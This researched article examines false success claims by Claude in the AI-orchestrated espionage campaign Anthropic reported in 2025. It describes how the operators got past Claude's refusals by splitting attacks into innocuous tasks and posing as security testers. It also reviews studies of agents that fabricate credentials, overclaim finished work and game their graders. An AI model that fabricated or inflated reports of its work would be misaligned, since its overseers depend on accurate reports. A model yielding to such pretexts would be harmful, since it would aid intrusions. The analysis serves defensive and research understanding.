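# False success claims by the AI agent in the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign

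## The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies for espionage. Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text and code in response to instructions. The hackers ran it through Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the model write and execute code on its own. Anthropic labeled the group GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it.

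Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic. The fullest account is its thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company also published a shorter announcement under the same title, and its staff later added details in interviews and before Congress. Anthropic named none of the victims.

Anthropic's automated monitoring detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and human investigators took over. Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that the detection came within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, the investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them,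 notified affected organisations and shared what they learned with the authorities.

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four. According to Graham, most of the attempts failed. Some early press stories wrongly reported that all 30 targets had been breached.

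Anthropic has published only an outline of its grounds for blaming China. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the group used to disguise its access to Claude, the match between its targets and those that Chinese state hackers are known to pursue, and the operators' habits, including Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a nine-to-six working day with weekends off in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and added that he could not disclose everything. Beijing denied any involvement, as Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*. MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the group as a "likely China nexus" actor, but its entry draws on Anthropic's account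 and does not independently confirm it. Anthropic later used slightly softer wording, describing the operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Hackers had used Claude before this. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 they were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware and phishing lures, and that after the release of Claude Code they used it to write scripts faster. In June Anthropic identified a case it called "vibe hacking", in which an intruder entered networks through compromised private connections and then directed the model closely at each step. The September operation was more automated. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, and software did most of the work in between.

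### Agents, tools and the operators' framework

An AI *agent* is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A chatbot can explain to a user how to check whether a password works, but an agent can try the password itself, read the system's response, and then try something else. A password is one kind of *credential*, a term that also covers keys and certificates that grant access to a system.

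Claude reached most of its outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a single type of port that fits many devices. The operators set up several MCP servers, programs that sit between the model and a group of tools. These servers let Claude run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser, analyse code, and receive signals confirming whether an attack had worked. Nearly all the tools behind the servers were ordinary open-source software that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

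The operators built what Anthropic calls a *framework* around the model. This software assigned tasks, tracked each attack's progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and collected the results of many separate sessions. Because the framework saved this information, an attack could run over several days and resume after a break without a person having to work out where it had stopped.

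Within the framework, a coordinating instance of Claude broke a complicated attack into small technical jobs and gave each to a *sub-agent*, another instance of the same model with one narrow task, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a credential. Claude Code has a built-in sub-agent feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, each sub-agent has its own purpose, permitted tools and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), and in the current version it returns only a summary to the instance that called it. Anthropic has not said whether GTG-1002 used this feature or its own arrangement. If the group's sub-agents worked in the same way, the coordinating instance would have learned what happened mainly from their summaries, without seeing the underlying output.

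Dividing the work into small jobs also helped deceive the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of real cybersecurity firms who were testing a client's defences. (According to the shorter announcement, they told Claude that it was itself such an employee.) They spread the work over a network of accounts so that no single account showed the whole pattern.

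### The six phases

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases, and the balance between model and people shifts from one to the next.

1. In the first phase, target selection, people did nearly everything. They chose an organisation, entered it into the framework and used the cover story to get Claude to cooperate.
2. Reconnaissance fell almost wholly to Claude. It catalogued each target's systems and looked for possible weak points, working on several targets at once and keeping a separate record for each. It then reported to the operators, who decided whether to go on.
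3. During vulnerability discovery, Claude searched for flaws that an attacker could exploit, wrote code to exploit them, tested whether that code worked and wrote up the findings. A person had to approve the move to active exploitation.
4. Once inside a network, Claude collected credentials, tested which systems each of them opened and used them to reach further machines, a process that security specialists call lateral movement. People reviewed the harvested credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
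5. Data collection was the phase where Anthropic saw the most extensive autonomy. Claude queried databases, extracted their contents and sorted the material by its value as intelligence, and an operator stepped in at the end to approve what the group would take.
6. Claude also wrote the documentation, and did so throughout the operation. Its files listed discovered services, harvested credentials, stolen data and the progress of each attack. Operators could hand work to one another with the help of these files, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed lasting access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals.

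Anthropic counts the sixth phase, documentation, as fully autonomous. The model that carried out the work also recorded the results, and the framework used that record to plan the next stage. A mistaken entry about a credential could therefore become the starting point for later steps unless something outside the model caught it.

### How much of the work the model did

Most coverage repeated Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, the hands-on steps of the intrusions. Anthropic added in the announcement that human intervention was necessary at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A campaign here seems to mean the operation against one target, since Anthropic elsewhere describes Claude as keeping a separate context for each active campaign. On that reading, 30 targets would have required at most 120 to 180 major human decisions.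 The real number was probably a good deal lower, because most of the attempts failed and many presumably never reached the later approvals.

Anthropic could see only how the operators used Claude, so it inferred the percentages from the volume and tempo of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that no human hacker could match. Claude also read far more data than it wrote. A model that explains things to a human reader produces a lot of text, so Anthropic took the imbalance as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen information by itself.

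In its announcement, Anthropic first gave the rate of activity as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, on 14 November, the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and recorded the change in a note at the foot of the page. The corrected rate is perhaps a thousand times lower, but still much faster than a person could work at a keyboard.

This evidence is good support for the claim that software, rather than a human typing instructions, drove most of the activity, but weaker support for any particular percentage. Anthropic has not published how it calculated Claude's share of the work from request volumes and activity patterns. A measure based on activity also counts useless steps the same as useful ones. For example, an agent that tries an invalid password on ten systems does a lot of tactical work but gains nothing. The 80 to 90 percent figure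 is therefore best read as Claude's share of the work performed, which may differ from its share of what the group accomplished.

Graham told Congress that, by Anthropic's preliminary estimate, Claude had let the group do the work of a ten-person team with a single human operator. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure, about ten people. This is also an estimate of labour, and Anthropic has not explained how it was calculated.

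None of these numbers seems to include the work of building the framework. Anthropic's description of the human 10 to 20 percent mentions only starting campaigns and authorising decisions. Klein told CyberScoop that a person had to put the framework together in advance, and that this was "the hardest part of this entire system" and the "human intensive" part. The framework had to handle scripts and servers and make sure that each step followed correctly from the last, and connecting Claude to its tools through MCP also took coding skill and planning. VentureBeat quotes Klein as saying that the hackers launched attacks "literally with the click of a button", but that came after a great deal of engineering.

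Descriptions of how autonomous the campaign was depend on which part of it they cover. Anthropic described a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum XChange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous". Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator. The people involved had to give permission and also judge whether Claude's reports were true.

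### The results that needed checking

In the summary of its report, Anthropic called it an important limitation that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" while working autonomously. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to carefully validate every claimed result, and that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

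Each of these is a *false success claim*, an agent's false report that a step succeeded or that a finding matters. Graham added in written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the model sometimes made up successes, reporting that it "had succeeded when in reality it had not", and that the extra time spent on validation limited the operation's effectiveness.

Anthropic's full report covers the false claims in three sentences and gives no numbers, but they bear directly on the estimates above. A model that does most of the work at several requests per second also makes claims faster than most people could check them one by one. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how often the claims are false and whether they can be tested with less effort than having a skilled person look at each.

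## What the false claims were and how well they are documented

Anthropic has described Claude's false claims only in words, and the wording differs among the full report, the shorter announcement and two statements by its staff. In November 2025 Jacob Klein gave an example in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks*. In December Logan Graham, a sworn witness, repeated the admission that Claude had made false claims in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

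| Account | How often | What Claude got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "frequently" overstated findings, "occasionally" fabricated data | Credentials that did not work; public information presented as critical discoveries |
| Anthropic, announcement | "occasionally" | Hallucinated credentials; public information presented as extracted secrets |
| Klein, in The Wall Street Journal | not stated | Access to internal systems that it had not entered |
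| Graham, to the House Committee on Homeland Security | "frequently" | False credentials; successes that had not happened |

The announcement uses the milder adverb for both errors, so someone who read only that page would think overstating was as rare as fabrication. Graham, by contrast, wrote that the models "frequently hallucinated" and defined hallucinating as making up incorrect information, which makes fabrication sound common, although the full report describes it as the rarer error.

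Anthropic probably did not count the errors again between November and December. "Hallucination" is a loose word, and Graham seems to have used it for every false report, whether or not Claude had invented anything. The full report is the best guide because it is the only one of the four accounts that distinguishes overstatement from invention. The difference would matter to anyone relying on the agent. An operator could assume that most reported items existed, and only had to judge their value, if Claude mostly overstated, but could not assume that an item existed if Claude often invented them.

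Anthropic's word "frequently" also doesn't give the share of the agent's claims that were false. An agent that reports 500 results a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong makes ten false claims a day, and the person reading its output might well call that frequent. They might also use the word for an agent that reports ten results and gets five wrong, even though the first agent is quite reliable and the second is close to useless.

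### Claims about access and claims about value

When Claude reported a credential that did not work, it made a false claim about access. Anyone who can connect to the system can check such a claim by trying to log in. The result can need some interpretation, because a password may work on one machine but not another, or stop working after its owner changes it.

When Claude presented public information as a critical discovery, the information itself was presumably accurate, but Claude misjudged its value by treating as secret or important something that anyone could have looked up. An operator cannot detect this mistake by attempting a login and has to search for the item elsewhere. Finding it on a public website refutes the claim, but failing to find it does not prove that it is secret.

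A confidential internal document can also be useless to an intelligence service, because it is out of date or the service already has a copy. Anthropic's investigators could recognise public information, but they would have had a much harder time recognising secrets that the group's customers did not want. The misjudgements that Anthropic noticed are therefore probably only some of those that Claude made.

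The false claims also differ in how much Claude made up. In a *fabrication*, the reported item is invented. In an *overstatement*, the item is real but the agent gives it more certainty or importance than it has, as when it presents public information as a critical discovery. A bad credential could be either, because Claude might have invented a password or found a real one in an old file and reported it as valid without trying it. The difference matters to an operator, since an expired password at least suggests that the agent reached the file, while an invented one casts doubt on everything else it reported in the same session. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude claimed "to have obtained credentials that didn't work", which covers both possibilities. The phrase "hallucinated credentials" in the announcement suggests invention.

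The announcement's other example is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "claimed to have extracted secret information" that was in fact public. "Extracted" implies taking the information out of a system, but if it was already on the open web, Claude may never have been inside the system it named. In that case, the claim was false about access as well as value. Klein described errors of this sort to The Wall Street Journal, saying Claude would report that it had got into an internal system when it had not. A published example would show which reading is right.

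### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see only the campaign's use of Claude, but this included more than one might expect because of how an agent works.

The group's tools ran on machines the group controlled, and the model ran on Anthropic's side. At every step the framework had to send the model the instructions, the earlier part of the session and whatever the last tool had returned, and the model sent back its next action or its report. All of this text passed through Anthropic, so a provider's logs can contain responses from a victim's systems, to the extent that the framework fed them back to the model.

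Anthropic therefore has several ways of learning that a credential had failed, although it has not said which of them it used. The simplest is to read further in the session, where a later step may try a password that Claude reported as working and the tool may return a refusal. Investigators could also search the session for the password. If it appears in Claude's report but in nothing that the tools returned or the operators typed, Claude made it up. Sometimes the operators raised the problem. Klein, paraphrasing their side for The Wall Street Journal, included the line "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Public information is easier still to identify, because investigators can look it up. Anthropic also notified the affected organisations, some of which may have helped to establish what was real.

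The logs would not show a person trying a password by hand, or a script in the framework doing so without reporting back to the model. They would not show what the operators said to one another or did with the stolen files. A false claim that nobody tested would look just like a true one. Investigators might also count a true claim as false, because a genuine credential might fail if the group had set up a tool badly or the victim had already changed the password.

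Anthropic probably undercounted the false claims, especially claims that a document was valuable. Claude systematically tested harvested credentials across the systems it found, so the logs should contain test results for many of them. They contain no comparable test of a document's value.

Anthropic wrote that its threat intelligence team also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data the case generated, but did not describe how the team checked Claude's analysis. Human investigators ran the inquiry, and mistakes matter less in sorting logs than in breaking into networks. But Anthropic's head of security had previously repeated an apparently false success claim by a Claude model. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recalls that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, publicly credited its Opus model with finding complex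 security flaws. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix for it. Clinton answered that he had written the post for a "broad, non-expert audience".

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic released no transcripts, not even a redacted excerpt of a false claim. Its two November documents omit the version of Claude that the group used, which matters because error rates vary between models. Anthropic did not say in which phases the false claims were worst. Its examples suggest the credential and data phases, but those examples may have been the easiest to explain. It also did not say whether a false claim ever fooled the operators, or whether false claims contributed to the many intrusions that failed.

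The number of human interventions is also missing. The "4-6 critical decision points" leave out times when an operator questioned a result or sent the model back to try again. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or returns the work to it, and any of those steps could have happened many times. The closest available figure is from Graham, who told Congress that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the campaign's tasks, reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models, but he did not say how much of that was reviewing and how much was directing.

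In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks and then listed what outsiders still did not know. She asked which tasks the AI had actually sped up and which ones standard tools could have done as well, how the chains of agents operated, where the model hallucinated, how often humans had to intervene, and how reliable the outputs were. The last three questions concern false success claims. She wanted to see prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points", because they help defenders know what to look for. Klein conceded to CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic", which confirms that a person was needed, but neither he nor Graham gave the number of interventions or the share of outputs that were reliable.

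Anthropic described the types of error in a sentence or two and published no examples of them, but some press coverage made the evidence look more detailed. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* refers to "several examples published by Anthropic" in which the model produced errors, including "obviously invalid credentials". Anthropic's wording doesn't suggest that the bad credentials were obvious. If they had been, the operators would have had little need to validate every result carefully.

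### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers objected to the report within days, mostly because of what it left out. A company that describes a hacking campaign normally publishes *indicators of compromise*, traces such as domain names, network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In another post, which appears in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he said that the practical impact was probably zero and that Anthropic had held back the indicators to avoid being called out over it.

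Others made the same complaint in more detail. A security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack, said little of the report was verifiable because it left out details readers would expect: the addresses the attacks came from, the names of the tools, the kind of information stolen, and advice on recognising an AI agent in one's own network. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Intel 471, told Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI* that the report had "none of the traditional components" of such reports, and that it would help to hear from one of the 30 targets.

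Together, these objections are serious. Anthropic is the only public source for the events, it decided what to release, and it has its own reasons to want its models to seem powerful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

Klein told CyberScoop in reply that Anthropic had shared indicators, but only with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. If that is right, Beaumont's suspicion that Anthropic had something to hide is much weaker, because specialists at rival companies could have noticed if the indicators had no substance. Anyone without access to the indicators still has to take Anthropic's word.

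Publishing the indicators would have done little to document the false claims. A network address can show that an intruder visited a system, but not that Claude reported a password worked when it did not. Documenting that would take transcripts, ideally compared with the victim's own records.

The month before, the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators of compromise, on a China-linked group that it calls UTA0388. Volexity studied the attacks from the victims' side and could not see an AI model directly. It inferred that the group used one from several signs, including the pace of the campaign and, in words quoted by The Stack, "nonsensical decisions made". In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see the model, but no victim or defender has publicly described what reached the targets.

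Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) questions the value of removing most of the human work if only a few of 30 attacks succeed, and asks whether more traditional methods would have done better. Both questions are fair, but answering the second would require a success rate for human teams attacking similar targets, which neither Anthropic nor Ars Technica provides.

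The success rate is very weak evidence about false claims, though. The rate of about 13 percent counts organisations (four successes out of 30), while the false claims were individual statements made during the attacks. An agent that correctly reported 26 failures would have the same success rate as one that falsely reported 26 break-ins. Most of the failures could also be due to well-defended targets rather than Claude's errors.

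Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, asked Ars Technica why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and "acid trips". His question rests partly on a misreading of Anthropic's figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, not the quality of the results. According to Anthropic, the attackers also got many hallucinated results and had to check for them.

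Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that errors such as hallucinated credentials, which people had to correct by hand, fit "advanced automation" better than true autonomy. Klein had already conceded much of this. How much work the human operators did is still disputed, and Mitrokotsa has no more data on that than anyone else outside Anthropic.

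### How much weight the admission can bear

Courts and historians tend to give more weight to statements that harm the person making them, since people seldom invent facts against their own interest. By that standard, Anthropic's admission that Claude made false claims is more credible than its estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. The admission weakens the company's headline claim that an AI did most of the work, and Anthropic could have left it out without anyone knowing, because outsiders had no access to the logs. Critics suspect Anthropic of either advertising its model's abilities or exaggerating the danger to influence regulation, and the admission works against both aims. For the same reason, the full report's "frequently" deserves more weight than the "occasionally" in the announcement, which Anthropic wrote for a wider public.

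The argument has limits, because the admission did Anthropic little harm. By late 2025, people who used language models already knew that the models made things up. The admission may even have helped Anthropic, since readers trust an account more when it includes some awkward details. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that the need to correct hallucinated findings was among the details that "ring true". Anthropic also had to explain in the same document why it keeps developing and releasing models that hackers can misuse, which is easier if the models still have a serious weakness as hackers.

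The three statements in the full report's passage vary in how well they are supported. Anthropic could observe the false claims in its logs, at least in part. It had to infer that they caused trouble for the operators, although operators asking Claude whether it is sure is decent evidence of that. The last statement, that false claims remain "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks", is a general judgement about the technology as of November 2025. It is also the most reassuring of the three, so the argument from self-interest doesn't support it.

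Graham, Klein and the two documents all report that Claude made false claims about access. Because all four accounts draw on one company's investigation, together they are only a little stronger as evidence than a single account would be.

### The June 2026 re-analysis

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with the rest of a set of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. It matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The paper attributes the score to the group's use of an agent to link the stages of an attack, with Claude choosing what to do next and which data to collect.

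Other sources add to the 2025 account that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. They also add that the group's successful intrusions reached critical infrastructure as well as government targets.

The maximum score does not show that false claims mattered little. Guru and colleagues add together three signals: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such signals, but they chose to add them so that a case would still register when one signal was weak or missing. They state that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. An operation could therefore score 100 whether the model was wrong in one claim out of a hundred or one out of three.

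The count of techniques is no more informative. Guru and colleagues drew it from written summaries of what each account did, so it shows which methods the group used Claude for, but not how often any of them failed. MITRE's own catalogue entry on the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, has the same gap. It lists the use of harvested credentials against databases, logging systems and other internal services, but omits that some of the credentials Claude reported did not work.

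## Why an agent reports success it has not had

Anthropic does not identify a cause for Claude's false claims. In its full report, the company calls them "AI hallucination in offensive security contexts" and adds only that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave too. Researchers have studied false success claims by those other models in some detail, mostly on ordinary work such as coding, file review and customer service. Their experiments support five possible causes, some much better than others, and more than one can act in the same session.

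An invented example can show how the causes connect. A sub-agent has to find a login for a company's file server, test it, and report to the coordinating instance. It reports a login that does not exist. Nothing Anthropic published describes such a case.

### Ambiguous tool results

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that even a tool's failure reaches the model only as text. If the text is unclear, the model can misinterpret it.

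Sometimes a tool's response contains no sign of trouble. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one query to a commercial data service. The correct version found 28,417 records. When they wrote the company-size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 records, the same number as when they left the range out. The service had apparently ignored the range, but it sent its normal success code every time, so an agent would have no reason to doubt the larger number.

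Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured what agents do with faulty results. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set one tool call in each run to go wrong in one of nine ways. Over 2,100 such runs, the agents got the right answer 45.6 percent of the time and reported failure or gave no result 37.1 percent of the time. In the remaining 17.3 percent they asserted a wrong or unsupported answer. (Kaynar and colleagues call all of these fabrications, even when the figures come from real but incomplete data.)

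When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, agents gave a false answer in 38.3 percent of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, when the full table came to $48,750. When the system refused access, agents gave false answers in 15.3 percent of runs and usually admitted that they had failed. A further test kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only the returned text. Misleading partial data led to false answers in 35.2 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent when the text plainly stated that the data was unavailable.

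In 91 percent of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agents repeated the call at most once. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in text before they acted, the overall rate of false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. An instruction never to invent values slightly reduced false answers overall but not for partial data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 percent, perhaps because an agent cannot disclose a gap it has not noticed.

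Agents misread output in everyday coding too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that filtered a checking tool's output down to one line, which showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the tool can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later check found one.

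Misreading explains only some of the bad credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign. A server that rejects a password normally gives a plain refusal, the kind of result that agents in the experiment handled most honestly. Misreading is more likely when the output is incomplete, or when a web page loads normally but shows only a login form.

In the invented example, the sub-agent opens an old settings file and the tool returns only the first half. The text includes an account name but ends before the password. No error appears, so the sub-agent carries on as if it had read the whole file.

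### Plausible values in place of missing ones

The sub-agent still needs a password, and a language model can always write one that looks right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to two parts of a model's development. The first is the early training on large amounts of text, in which a model learns to produce likely continuations. It will make errors wherever it cannot distinguish false statements from true ones. Passwords are an extreme case, because a good password is random and an invented one looks just like a real one.

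The second reason is how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost *c* points, a guess would score *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the established tests because they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would change the incentive.

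Models may have better information about their own uncertainty than their answers suggest. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models estimated fairly well which of their multiple-choice answers were right. Kaynar and colleagues also found that a one-sentence instruction against inventing values cut false answers from 15 to 6 percent when the system had refused access, which made the gap obvious. The agents were evidently already able to report the failure in more than half of the cases where they would otherwise have invented a value.

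*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a case of the same thing in a single session. A model working on a data-analysis task could not get its code to run. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no real data yet, but then gave hypothetical values as its final answer.

The sub-agent in the example does something similar. It pairs a real account name with an invented password that fits the company's naming style, and the real name makes the password more convincing.

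### Training that rewards the appearance of completion

The sub-agent also had to test the login. If the test timed out, an accurate report would include the timeout, but agents often leave such things out.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and used the session records to see which files each agent had opened. They did not break any of the agents' tools, and the files fit within every model's context window. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention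 the gap.

The false claims also hid real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened every file. But these rates are probably higher than in most agent work, since Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

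Yang and colleagues studied real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 work reports. They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. About 69 percent of these overstated what the work had achieved, for example by announcing that a task was finished when a required part was missing.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that later training may be the cause. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. If the grader sees only the final report, it cannot tell work the agent did from work it only reported. A report that admits a gap may even score lower than one that claims success. This hardly matters on easy tasks, because an agent that says it has finished usually has. It matters more on long or tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming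 to have done it.

AI graders seem to reward confident language. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five of them on customer-service sessions where a database recorded the actual outcome. The graders scored sessions with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the outcome. The best arrangement reached 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

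Advani also found that agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but in only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can check them, or the customer's objections may have exposed the failure before the session ended. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

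The best evidence that rewards can teach false reporting comes from training runs that went wrong:

- Yang and colleagues recount the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that developers trained to imitate the outputs of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to those outputs, which raised its scores from an AI grader without making it more accurate.
- OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A passage from OpenAI that the forum user Jayjader reposted blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI still tests for the behaviour in its safety documentation for GPT-5.4.
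- According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

The last remedy did not solve the problem. In Smyth and colleagues' tests of the GPT-5.6 models, which were released after it, 93.6 percent of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. OpenAI has also published reasoning in which a model tried to work out what answer its grader would accept and wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation".

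None of this proves that rewards caused the false claims in other models, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether they did. They offer a second explanation, in which the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false claims would appear only on harder tasks after release.

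Developers now measure the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, as cited in Digital Applied's commercial blog post *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6 percent of cases, against 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' study, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. The two tests use different tasks and count different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 coding tasks, but that category is much broader than overclaiming.

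In the example, the sub-agent omits the timeout and reports that it has "obtained and validated" a login.

### Work split among sub-agents

Splitting the work into small jobs helped to deceive Claude, and it could also have made Claude a worse judge of what it found, because it worked on each job "without access to the broader malicious context", as Anthropic put it. To recognise a document as public, an agent needs to know what the organisation has already published, and only another sub-agent may have that information. A sub-agent told to look for sensitive material has good reason to report a discovery when it finds a file with "internal" in its title.

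The evidence for this inference is indirect. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested how agents handle sensitive information passed to them by another agent. When the information came with an explicit restriction, two models leaked it in 2 and 1 of 48 runs. Without the restriction, they leaked it in 48 and 37. The receiving agents rarely added a missing restriction. Those agents treated secrets as shareable, while Claude made the reverse mistake of treating public information as secret. In both cases, the agent needs to know whether the information is secret and cannot tell from the text.

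Useful evidence also gets lost between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,430 session records in which agents failed to find, interpret, share or check evidence properly. In 567 of them, an agent supported its answer with weak, invented or irrelevant evidence. In other failures, an agent did not share a relevant result with the agents that needed it.

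There is stronger evidence that coordinating agents pass on claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews with six models, requiring sub-agents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Sub-agents helped with the work, and most models opened every file more often when they used them. But when a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models' rates were higher than without sub-agents, while the GPT models' rates were at or near 100 percent either way. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

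The coordinating instance in the example receives one line about the login. It doesn't see the half-read file or the timeout, so it has no more reason to doubt this login than a real one. Suppose the same sub-agent also sends back a staff handbook that it describes as confidential. Anyone can download the handbook from the company's website, but a different instance catalogued the website.

### Summaries and handoff files

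Agents can keep files for later sessions, as Claude did in the campaign, and they also summarise within a session. When the history grows too long for the context window, the model writes a summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex do it automatically (Chu 2026, *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*).

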